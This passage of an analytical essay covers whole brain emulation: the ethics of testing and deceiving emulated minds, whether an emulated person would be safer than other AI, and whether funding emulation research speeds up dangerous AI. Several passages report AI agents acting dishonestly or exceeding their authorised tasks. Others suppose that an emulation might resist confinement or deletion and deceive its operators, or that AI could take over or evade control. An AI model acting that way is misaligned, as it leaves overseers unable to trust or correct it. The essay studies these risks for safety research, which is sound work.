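Emma, a fictional emulation that a company makes by combining scans of thousands of volunteers, illustrates the problem. She is confused at first and becomes coherent only after millions of simulated years of adjustment. The company then tricks her into believing she has escaped and watches what she does. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and repeats the test. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and finally sells copies of her as workers.

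Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs in this story: creating Emma for use, destroying earlier versions of her, causing her to suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any say in the rules she lives under. They also warn that an unusual mind might suffer in ways people can't imagine.

They then consider several defences. The company might give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm, but generosity to someone doesn't normally make it acceptable to hurt them, and pleasure for a later version can't compensate one that has been deleted. The company might also claim that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise succeed first, but if every company reasoned like that, they would create the race they feared.

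Consent doesn't solve the problem either. Emma can't agree to the process that creates her, and she can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she is deceived. If her makers have shaped her to agree, her agreement means little. She also changes so much during training that consent given at one stage might not apply at the next.

This argument is persuasive for Emma but weaker for a faithful copy of one volunteer. The volunteer could agree before the scan to specific tests, including some deception, as people do in psychology experiments. A good copy would remember agreeing and wouldn't need millions of years of adjustment. But it might change its mind once it knew what being an emulation was like, and participants in ordinary research can withdraw. A badly damaged copy might not understand the choice. So the volunteer would need to agree beforehand to what should happen to damaged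 copies, and an independent guardian would need the power to stop a trial.

Emma's story also involves far more experience than an early project could afford. At $350 million per simulated year, $10 billion would buy less than 30 years of emulated life. One stage of Emma's testing lasts 10 billion simulated years, which would cost about 30,000 times the world's annual economic output. An earlier stage runs around five million times faster than real time, while present-day chips might reach 4.5 times real time. The first trials could still wrong the people in them, but suffering on Emma's scale would require much cheaper computing.

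*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) focuses on the power an emulation's operators would have over it. They could delete it, alter it or copy it in secret, and it might depend on them as fully as a small child depends on a parent. Chomanski argues that whether it is acceptable to create someone in this position depends on whether institutions can prevent abuse, and prefers competing institutions to a single authority. Competition would help if an emulation could move to a better host. But it could also make things worse, because each extra host with a copy might mistreat it, and Bradley and Saad point out that people buying meat often choose the cheaper product over the more humane one.

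### The view that no program can suffer

None of these harms would be real if software can't feel anything. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and argued that a simulated brain wouldn't have a mind. On some biological views, consciousness depends on living cells or their chemistry. Chomanski describes Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. A model that tracks only spikes would leave out this conversion. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so even a perfect brain simulation might have almost no consciousness if it ran on an ordinary computer.

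Some sceptics also think people are too ready to see minds in machines. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* argues that people wrongly assume intelligence and consciousness go together because of biases such as treating humans as the model for everything else. These biases are a good reason to doubt a chatbot's claims about its feelings, but they are less relevant to an emulation, which would share the brain's internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

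The philosopher David Chalmers makes a well-known argument for the other side. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person would still say that they see colours and feel pain. If their experience were fading, they would be badly wrong about it without noticing, even though their reasoning was intact. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain. A defender of the biological view can reply that no electronic part could do the whole job of a neuron, or that people could be wrong in this way.

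Sandberg told Live Science that the question may stay open until someone can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would help reveal faults, since a copy that reported pain when the original had none would clearly be faulty. But it couldn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a faithful copy of someone who believes they are conscious would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

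Developers will therefore have to act without knowing whether an emulation is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has interests that matter morally, but unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that those interests are comparable to a person's. They argue that even a 1% risk is far more than airlines or drinks companies may impose on their customers. Someone confident in a biological theory of consciousness might choose a lower figure, but would need very strong evidence to justify ignoring the risk, and no theory yet has such evidence.

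Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest several policies, including a moratorium, bans on particular designs, legal protection, and a tax that rises with a system's signs of consciousness and with how badly its owner treats it. A laboratory could take simpler precautions straight away, such as testing each component separately before running a whole brain, keeping the first runs short, pausing automatically at signs of pain or seizures, and giving the emulation a way to ask for a pause.

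Short runs can't reveal faults that develop slowly, so a team would eventually have to run an emulation for months or years. By then it might have friends, plans and a strong wish to continue, so before starting the trial, the team should have the money to keep the emulation running afterwards.

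## Whether an emulated person would be safer than other AI

Even if researchers could run a faithful copy of a human being that learned and remembered as the original did, it might not be safer than de novo AI. Developers design and train de novo AI, such as today's language models, without copying a particular brain.

### The case for copying a person

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gives an early version of the safety argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Salamon argues that most changes to the world as large as those a powerful AI could make would kill everyone, and that designing an AI whose goals avoid this is very hard. An emulation, by contrast, would start with human goals. People also know roughly what humans are like, so they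 could prepare many of the safety measures before the first emulation existed.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gives more reasons to think an emulated person would be safer than other AI. A copy would have safeguards such as compassion, and a brain can tolerate small errors. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. A single bad emulation would also be unlikely to take over the world immediately, since none of the seven billion existing human-level minds had done so.

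Eth expects safety to fall as AI becomes more brain-like, then rise steeply as AI comes close to copying a particular person. Brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, could be as hard to understand as a brain and have none of a person's compassion.

Supporters mainly want to copy trusted researchers and have the copies work on AI alignment. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion among researchers, describes this as running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because it could speed up the development of other AI, but accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful.

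The argument combines several premises, some much better supported than others.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| A faithful copy starts with the original's values | Follows from what "faithful" means |
| The original can be trusted with new kinds of power | Past conduct, in ordinary conditions |
| Testers could recognise a dangerous copy | Established tests for people, which are poor at finding rare behaviour |
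| The values would survive copying, editing and competition | Judgement, with some evidence against it |
| Emulations would make later AI safer | Judgement |
| Emulations would arrive early enough to help | Forecasts mostly suggest they wouldn't |

### Inherited values and new power

A faithful copy of a person would inherit that person's values, which might be bad. Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, Bostrom doubted that human nature is a good template, because people are often not very nice.

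Supporters can reply that a project would choose whom to copy. Eth expects people to prefer uploading someone more ethical than themselves over someone less ethical, especially while the technology is new and the public is debating it. That is plausible for a public project, but Eth also accepts that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves.

Even a careful choice of whom to emulate would depend on how candidates had behaved as ordinary people, and some evidence suggests that power changes behaviour. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose, were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Honest participants behaved better at first, but power later affected them too.

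A 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues is more encouraging. It found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. Choosing carefully whom to emulate might therefore help. But the stakes in both studies were small, and neither put people in a position close to that of someone who can be copied and put in charge of powerful AI.

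Copying one person also removes the protection that institutions get from having different people. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of abusing great power, and an abuse needs three votes out of five. With five different people who decide independently, the chance that at least three would abuse their power is about 0.9%. Five copies of one person would probably decide alike, so the chance would be close to 10%. A project could avoid this by emulating five different people, but it would have to scan and destroy five brains.

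An emulation would also have interests. A kind and honest person might still resist being confined, put to work without pay or deleted, and might feel justified in deceiving the people responsible. The worse its operators treated it, the less they could rely on the original person's record of good behavior to predict how it would act.

Current AI doesn't set a high standard for trustworthiness. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers documented cases of AI agents acting dishonestly or going beyond the tasks they were authorised to do. A copy of a conscientious professional would probably do better at routine work. But people also lie and exceed their authority, and nobody has compared professionals with AI agents under the same conditions. Their existing records are hard to compare because testers can put an AI system through thousands of tempting situations, while a person might face one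 in a career.

### Which kind of mind is easier to inspect

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is a sceptical 2026 memo by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who has worked on biosecurity at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system, partly because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it.

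Operators could record every simulated neuron in an emulation, just as developers can record every number inside a language model. In both cases the difficulty is working out what the recordings mean. One advantage of language models is that many write out their reasoning, though not always accurately. Another is that they are much cheaper to test. A leading model could produce 300 answers of 2,000 words each for less than $30 at the prices Binder gives. Running 300 one-hour trials with an emulation would cost $2.7 million at the earlier estimate of $9,000 an hour.

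An emulation has the advantage that people have long experience of how human minds go wrong. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that people usually fail in familiar ways, and asks whether an emulation would be human or only "humanish", meaning that it looked human but worked differently. The participant expects that researchers could find out by checking whether its responses have the same causes as a biological brain's.

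That check would be good evidence about an unmodified copy, but it would be less useful once someone had edited the copy, because there would no longer be a biological brain to compare it with. *Superintelligence 27* also gives Bostrom's reply that designers can make an AI easy to understand from the start. That reply is weaker for today's language models, which get most of their abilities from training rather than from a written design.

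Psychologists would probably understand an unmodified copy of a well-known person better than they understand a language model. They could predict what would upset or tempt it and notice when it was acting out of character. But if it set out to deceive them, they would have the same trouble detecting its lies as they have with a clever human liar, and they couldn't yet detect them by reading its neurons.

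### How copying and competition could change values

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an owner could get the most work out of an emulation. The owner would save its state when it was rested and concentrating well, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Since people spend much of their time tired, bored or asleep, this might increase output several-fold.

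Most people would object to being deleted every hour. Emulations of those who didn't would be more profitable, so owners would make more copies of them, whether or not they were kind. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". In a free market, owners would keep adding copies until wages barely covered the cost of hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let one group price the others out.

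Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) also predicts that market forces would decide who is copied. Eth takes some comfort from the book because Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. Hanson sees weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding and trustworthy. But Eth acknowledges that selection for profit would probably outweigh any public preference for copying ethical people, and that fierce competition could lead companies to neglect safety when they build new AI.

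Competition could also push owners to edit the emulations. They could try thousands of changes on thousands of copies, keep whichever worked best and delete the rest. Shulman warns that, to survive, companies might have to adopt a change that raised output even if it also raised the risk of insanity or altered values. The drug experiments described earlier suggest that an edit meant to improve concentration could easily affect values too.

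The same tools could keep values stable. Operators could thoroughly test one copy of a saved emulation, including in staged situations, then use only fresh copies from the same saved state and replace each one before experience changed it. Shulman suggests that two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of such copies. A government could also fill its police and army with copies of one loyal person. That could protect a democratic constitution or create a permanent dictatorship, depending on who chose the person and what the copies were told to do.

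Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values across a large group is difficult. People manage it in teams and firms but much less well in whole nations. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no way to merge their knowledge into a single mind that could then be copied. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the same coordination. For example, an emulation could agree before it was copied that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

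Hanson's point about learning is a serious problem for anyone who wants copies to do safety research. A researcher needs months or years to become an expert on a new problem. If operators reset the copy every week, it would have to relearn the subject from its own notes. If they let it run, it could keep what it learned, but its values could also change. At 4.5 times normal speed, it would live through a year in 81 days, so its operators would have less time to notice such a change.

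### Making an emulation smarter

An emulation only as clever as its original might not be able to control a much more capable AI, so some proposals involve improving the emulation. Salamon expects this to be difficult, because the brain did not evolve to be easy to modify and resembles badly organised code. She also warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises interviews in which others raised similar doubts. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study catastrophic risks, suggested that some very capable emulations might not be quite human, and that they might gain some advantage by giving up part of their humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that an engineered system would be a better basis.

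Eth answers that emulations wouldn't want to become people they would disapprove of, so they would be careful about changing themselves. They would also have better safeguards than someone taking an untested drug, because they could try each change on a copy, compare it with the original and go back to the saved version if something went wrong.

Comparing each upgraded version with the previous one would catch a large, sudden change in values but could miss a gradual one. Suppose each of 50 upgrades altered 1% of the moral judgments that were still unchanged. Each version would agree with the previous one about 99% of the time, but the final version would share only about 61% of the original's judgments (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Testers should therefore compare every version with the original and let unmodified copies decide whether to accept it. Even then, these copies might not understand a much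 smarter version's reasons well enough to tell a moral improvement from a moral failure.

### One dangerous transition or two

Emulations might only delay more powerful AI. The structure of the human brain limits how capable an emulation can become, so Bostrom expected that someone would eventually build more capable AI from scratch. The world would then have to survive the arrival of emulations and, later, of advanced AI. If advanced AI came first and went well, it could help people handle emulation safely, leaving only one major danger.

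An example with invented numbers shows how much emulations would have to help. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI comes first, e the risk from emulations, and q the risk from advanced AI after emulations exist. Developing emulations first is safer only if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − q) < p

If p is 20% and e is 5%, q has to be below about 16%, so these fairly safe emulations would need to reduce the later risk by only about a fifth. If e is 15%, q has to be below about 6%, so these more dangerous emulations would need to remove most of the later risk.

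*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons the later risk might be lower. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to the new AI in ability, so the AI's arrival would be less of a shock and they might find it easier to control. Emulations might also be smarter than people. The group that developed emulation first would have a longer lead, so it could build advanced AI with less pressure from rivals.

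Salamon illustrates the last point with the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If researchers ran 1,000 times faster, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 years of thinking time. At the 4.5 times estimated earlier, it would give them 18 years. Eighteen years would still be valuable, but it isn't long enough to assume they would solve a problem they had failed to solve before. Computers and laboratory experiments would also seem slower to them, which would give them more time to study each generation of AI but would delay any work that depended on experiments.

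It is also unclear whether emulations would improve more slowly than AI built from scratch. Eth thinks they would, because the brain is hard to modify. Bostrom was less sure. He noted that slower progress would give people more time to respond but would also make competition between several powerful groups more likely.

Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, while Bostrom concluded that the effect was unclear. Both were considering a world in which emulations came first, which now looks unlikely. Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, but human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Binder estimates that even if AGI started work on emulation as soon as it arrived, scanning and validation would take at least six months with nearly everything going right, and probably more than a year.

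Emulations would therefore probably arrive too late to replace the first dangerous transition. They could still help if governments paused AI development after AGI but before much more capable systems existed, and the pause lasted long enough for researchers to build and test emulations.

### A workforce of trusted copies

If such a pause happened, copies of trusted people could study alignment or supervise AI systems. Binder gives a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalent chips in the world by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations at 20,000 chips each, which at 4.5 times normal speed would provide the thinking time of about 90 people. The same chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model. Renting the chips would cost about $7 billion a year, enough to hire 17,500 professionals full-time at $200 an hour.

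The project's best researcher would also have to die to be scanned. Binder warns that a slightly inaccurate copy might be "someone who is effectively drunk or insane". For most work, it would make more sense to keep the researcher alive and give them good AI tools.

Emulations would be more useful for jobs that only a particular person could do, such as continuing the work of an expert who had died. They might also supervise AI systems too fast for ordinary people to follow, though running 4.5 times faster than a person would help little against a system running thousands of times faster. If the cost fell a hundredfold, an hour of emulated thinking would cost about $90 and a large workforce would become realistic. Its trustworthiness would still depend on who was copied and the conditions the emulations worked in.

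### A starting point for superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any person, while keeping its human values. Binder thinks this would work only if everyone else stopped improving de novo AI, which would by then be more capable and easier to modify. Binder also expects the effects of changing an emulated brain to be harder to interpret than the effects of changing a system whose structure people had designed.

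Eth describes an alternative in which the emulated brain stays human and an attached AI does the difficult thinking. The emulation would supply the goals, much as the brain's emotional systems help to set a person's goals. Connecting an AI to a simulated brain would be easier than connecting one to a living brain. But the emulation would have to understand the AI's actions well enough to judge them, or the AI could carry out the emulation's wishes in ways the emulation would have rejected. If the emulation was also much slower than the AI, it could approve only broad plans.

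This is the riskiest of the uses, because it gives the most power to a mind whose values have had the most chances to change. The hybrid at least keeps an unmodified person in the system, but it still requires aligning the AI. There is no experimental evidence that either version would keep human values intact.

### A specimen of human values

An emulation could also stay in a laboratory as a working example of human values for researchers to study while they align other AI. It wouldn't need authority over anyone, so a mistake about its character would be much less dangerous. Eth suggests that emulations could teach an AI human values by giving it more feedback than people have time to provide. The report on the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop lists a similar use, helping to train AI systems that learn from human judgments.

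Binder doubts that this would add much, because language models already contain a detailed picture of human values from the text they were trained on, and researchers can interview living people. This is a strong objection to using emulations for ordinary feedback, since a paid participant can answer the same questions for a tiny fraction of $9,000 an hour.

One emulation also couldn't represent humanity. To estimate to within 10 percentage points how many people hold a particular moral view, researchers would need a random sample of about 96 people. A survey company can reach that many in a day, but an emulation project would have to scan 96 brains.

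However, an emulation would allow experiments that nobody can do on a living person. Researchers could ask it to judge a dilemma, then restart it from the same state and change one detail, so that its first answer couldn't influence its second. They could silence a small group of neurons and see whether it still cared about fairness. They could give two identical copies different arguments and compare what each came to believe. Experiments like these might show how a person's values work, which a language model's description of human values can't show.

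Researchers would learn most from experiments lasting years, because many people want AI to follow the values they would hold after long reflection, not only those they hold now. These experiments would also need the most accurate update rules. If a copy changed its mind after ten simulated years, researchers would have to work out whether the original person would have reached the same view or whether a small error in the model caused the change.

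## Whether to speed up emulation research

A funder who believes that an emulated person would be safer than other AI could still be right not to fund emulation research. The money might speed up emulation too little to matter, or it might help someone else build a less safe kind of AI first.

### Emulation dates and AI progress

Even optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the late 2040s. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continues, they will reach a working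 year of 2,000 hours after

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) × 3.6 ≈ 22 months

That would be in autumn 2028, about 20 years before the first human emulation.

A time horizon of a year isn't the same as AGI, partly because today's models are well suited to tasks that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

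The measurements are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is little more than one doubling, so it would shift the date by only about four months.

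Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. But even if the true horizon is 27 hours divided by 41, or about 40 minutes, and doubles only once a year, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 2038, roughly a decade before the first human emulation.

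AI progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of models from the AI company Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz takes the same assessment as a sign that AI could start improving itself, with few people involved, as early as 2027 (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

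AI could also help emulation arrive sooner, but an AI system that could save neuroscientists 20 years of work would already be the kind of powerful AI that emulation was supposed to come before.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

Emulations are therefore likely to affect the arrival of advanced AI only if governments or companies slow AI down, or if progress stalls on its own. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder estimates how long each step towards an emulation would take with AGI doing much of the work. Finding out how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing a mouse emulation 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. If each step has to wait for the previous one, the total is 7 to 20 months.

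Many people in the AI industry now support some kind of slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible without starting one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under it, outsiders would test the most capable models, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Four 90-day waits would add up to about a year, but AI would be several generations more advanced by the end.

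None of these ideas is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have made three major proposals on advanced AI. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to the slowdown that emulation would need, but other countries would have to slow down too.

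### Partial emulations and brain-inspired AI

Emulation research could also make AI more dangerous before any emulation exists. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that data gathered for emulation could teach people enough neuroscience to build brain-inspired AI, which he thought less safe than other AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops the argument much further in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. A human emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain. Researchers will work these out gradually, so they will have partial emulations, or the tools to make them, long before they have worked out every feature. Benson-Tilsen counts even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron as a partial emulation. AI developers could take whatever was useful and train it into something capable but not human.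 Solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would therefore be "quite bad", even though solving nearly all of them would be very good.

The argument depends on a difference between ability and values. A system can become more capable by using a few of the brain's methods, but it may need nearly all of the relevant biology to care about people as a person does. Using training to fill gaps in the biology, as described earlier, makes the problem worse.

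Benson-Tilsen considers three ways around the problem and rejects them all. A secret project would need too many people for too many years to prevent leaks. A team that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still need partial models to test its methods, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could already have copied a piece of cortex. A team could also leave out the update rules, but a copy that behaves like a person for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

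One reader suggested that short-lived copies could be useful if many of them passed work to each other. Benson-Tilsen guessed that this was unlikely to work if each copy lasted 30 minutes, might work if each lasted 5 to 10 hours, and would probably work if each lasted a month. Copies that last a month would need good update rules, which are also what developers of brain-inspired AI most want.

Another reader objected that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so a leak would add little. Benson-Tilsen replied that supporters expect an emulation to have some important ability that AI lacks. If so, the research must at some point put that ability into a computer, where others could use it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations because they would be more capable than AI, but it is less persuasive to those who want them because they would be more trustworthy, since leaking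 human values wouldn't make other AI more powerful.

The same reader thought that emulation would be the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. Benson-Tilsen answered that emulation research is itself AGI research, and would undermine the ban by producing new learning methods. This is a serious problem for supporters, because an emulation could probably help only during a slowdown, which is also when leaks do the most harm. Leaks do the least harm while AI companies are advancing quickly by other means.

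### How much a leak would speed up AI

Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

Binder's full range is 0.2 to 4 days. To support the low figure for neuroscience, the memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Neuroscience directly caused only two of them, the more recent in 1989.

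Benson-Tilsen doesn't dispute this history, but thinks it says little about the future, because researchers haven't got far enough with emulation for AI developers to have had much to take. Binder's average is a reasonable guide to the effect of an ordinary grant for microscopes, but a poor guide to that of the rare grant that leads to discovering how the cortex learns. Binder considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. Even if such a discovery adds only a few days to the average, whoever funded it would have done far more harm than the average suggests.

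### Byrnes's case for mapping

In the 2023 post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Byrnes argues that funders should treat mapping the brain differently from working out how it learns. Byrnes compares a map of the cortex to a list of a trained AI model's parameters. The map records what the animal has learned but gives only indirect evidence of how it learned it. Neuroscientists also already know a lot about the cortex, so another map would add little.

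Maps would be much more useful for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks people's inborn social drives originate. Those regions contain many small circuits that do different jobs. In a 2026 reply to Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome wouldn't explain them by itself, but it would help researchers choose which to study.

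Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives before anyone understands how the cortex learns, ideally long before. Otherwise, developers might be able to build a powerful brain-inspired AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. But most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms currently work on the learning systems.

Benson-Tilsen is less sure that maps are harmless, because someone could take a published map of a mouse brain, multiply the cortex many times and train the result. The fly model that learned to avoid an odour gives this concern some support, since its programmers made a real connectome learn by supplying their own learning rule. But learning to avoid one odour is far from general intelligence, and Byrnes's main point, that a static map contains little information about learning, still looks right.

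Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably do harm, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that mapping might be an exception. They differ mainly over how much they would let AI progress speed up in exchange for progress on alignment. Benson-Tilsen would accept almost no speedup, because people who made that trade in the past often got it wrong. Byrnes would require a large gain in alignment but would judge each project separately.

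In 2023, Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a connectome of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. Those dates now look too hopeful, since nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain. Byrnes now suggests 2040, 2050 or later for a basic map of a human brain.

### Why the order of progress matters

How suddenly emulations arrive will depend largely on which comes last: scanning, an understanding of how neurons work and change, or computing power.

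| Last to arrive | How emulations would spread | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A few slow, expensive emulations at first, then more as chips improve | Years |
| Scanning | Many copies soon after the first good scan | Some, because thousands of microscopes are hard to hide |
| Understanding | Many copies soon after someone finds the missing rules for scans already in storage | Possibly very little |

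Spare computing power makes a sudden arrival possible because one emulation can be copied onto every suitable computer. Binder gives a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalent chips by the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Suppose the missing step took another decade, during which the stock of chips grew tenfold and better software cut the number needed per emulation to 2,000. There would then be room for

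1 billion ÷ 2,000 = 500,000 emulations

AI companies would be using most of those chips, but even 1% of the chips could run 5,000 copies of the first person scanned. Governments would have little time to decide who could own or copy an emulation, or how to protect it.

If 20,000 of today's chips are enough to run an emulation, computing power won't be the last requirement to be met. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation that tracked the chemistry inside cells would need 10²⁵ operations a second. That is nearly 4,000 times what the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 could do, which is about 2.7 × 10²¹. If emulation requires that much detail, computing power probably would be the last requirement to be met, and emulations would arrive more gradually.

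Funding scans first makes it more likely that they will be ready before researchers understand how the brain works. Byrnes sees an advantage in this order. If human connectomes were already stored, the discoveries that made brain-inspired AI possible might make emulation possible at almost the same time. With secrecy and luck, emulations might even exist for a few years before brain-inspired AI did.

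Byrnes also says this might fail if the stored scans lack essential data, or if developers replace the parts of the brain they don't understand with artificial ones. The result could be a powerful AI that isn't a copy of anyone. This order also gives the least warning, so a funder who pays for human scans should support work on laws for emulations at the same time.

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations of simple animals would give people time to prepare. They would if the first human emulation came decades after the first worm emulation, as current forecasts imply. But on Binder's schedule for a project run by AGI, a human emulation would come only a few months after a mouse emulation.

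### What arriving nine days sooner is worth

Binder also calculates how much a grant made today could help during a future slowdown. If AGI arrives in five years, the field would spend about $250 million by then without the grant, and Binder guesses that all its work would shorten the later project by one month. A $100 million grant would make up about 30% of the new $350 million total, so Binder credits it with 0.3 months, or about nine days.

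Those nine days matter only if the slowdown lasts long enough for the faster project to finish but collapses before the slower one would have. Let T be the length of the faster project in months, Δ the time the grant saves, and h a constant monthly rate of collapse. The chance that the grant makes the difference is then

V = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

The first factor is the chance that the slowdown lasts T months, and the second is the chance that it then collapses within the next Δ. V is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the slowdown lasts as long as the project on average. For a 12-month project,

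V = Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Other assumptions give different results.

| Length of project | Average length of slowdown | Time saved | Chance the grant makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 0.3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 0.3 months | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 10 years | 0.3 months | 0.2% |
| 7 months | 7 months | 0.3 months | 1.6% |
| 20 months | 20 months | 0.3 months | 0.6% |
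| 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 8% |

A slowdown could be too short for either project to finish, or long enough for both. The time saved is the most important figure and has the least evidence behind it.

The 0.9% limit applies only if the risk of collapse is the same every month, which it would not be under an agreement with an expiry date. If the slowdown were certain to end between month 6 and month 18, with every date equally likely, nine days would be worth 0.3 months out of 12, or 2.5%.

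Binder uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if so, a 10% chance that countries would agree to a slowdown. It then assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The $100 million would therefore have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Smaller grants do more per dollar, because Binder expects the first $10 million to save half as much time as the full $100 million.

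The estimated benefit is much larger under more hopeful assumptions. Recent support for pacing AI might justify putting the chance of a slowdown above 10%. If both of the 10% chances were 30%, and the field's work saved six months instead of one, the benefit would be 54 times as large, or about one chance in 6,000.

A funder should compare the harm from accelerating AI by one day, which Binder calls negligible, with the grant's estimated benefit, which is also tiny. Suppose an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing a day would then add about 0.0027 points of risk. Binder's estimated benefit is 0.0003 points, so the grant would do about nine times as much harm as good. With the more hopeful assumptions, the benefit would be 0.016 points, about six times the harm. The calculation therefore can't establish whether the grant would help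 or hurt, and a funder needs much better evidence about leaks and slowdowns before spending $100 million for the sake of AI safety.

### What each position would fund

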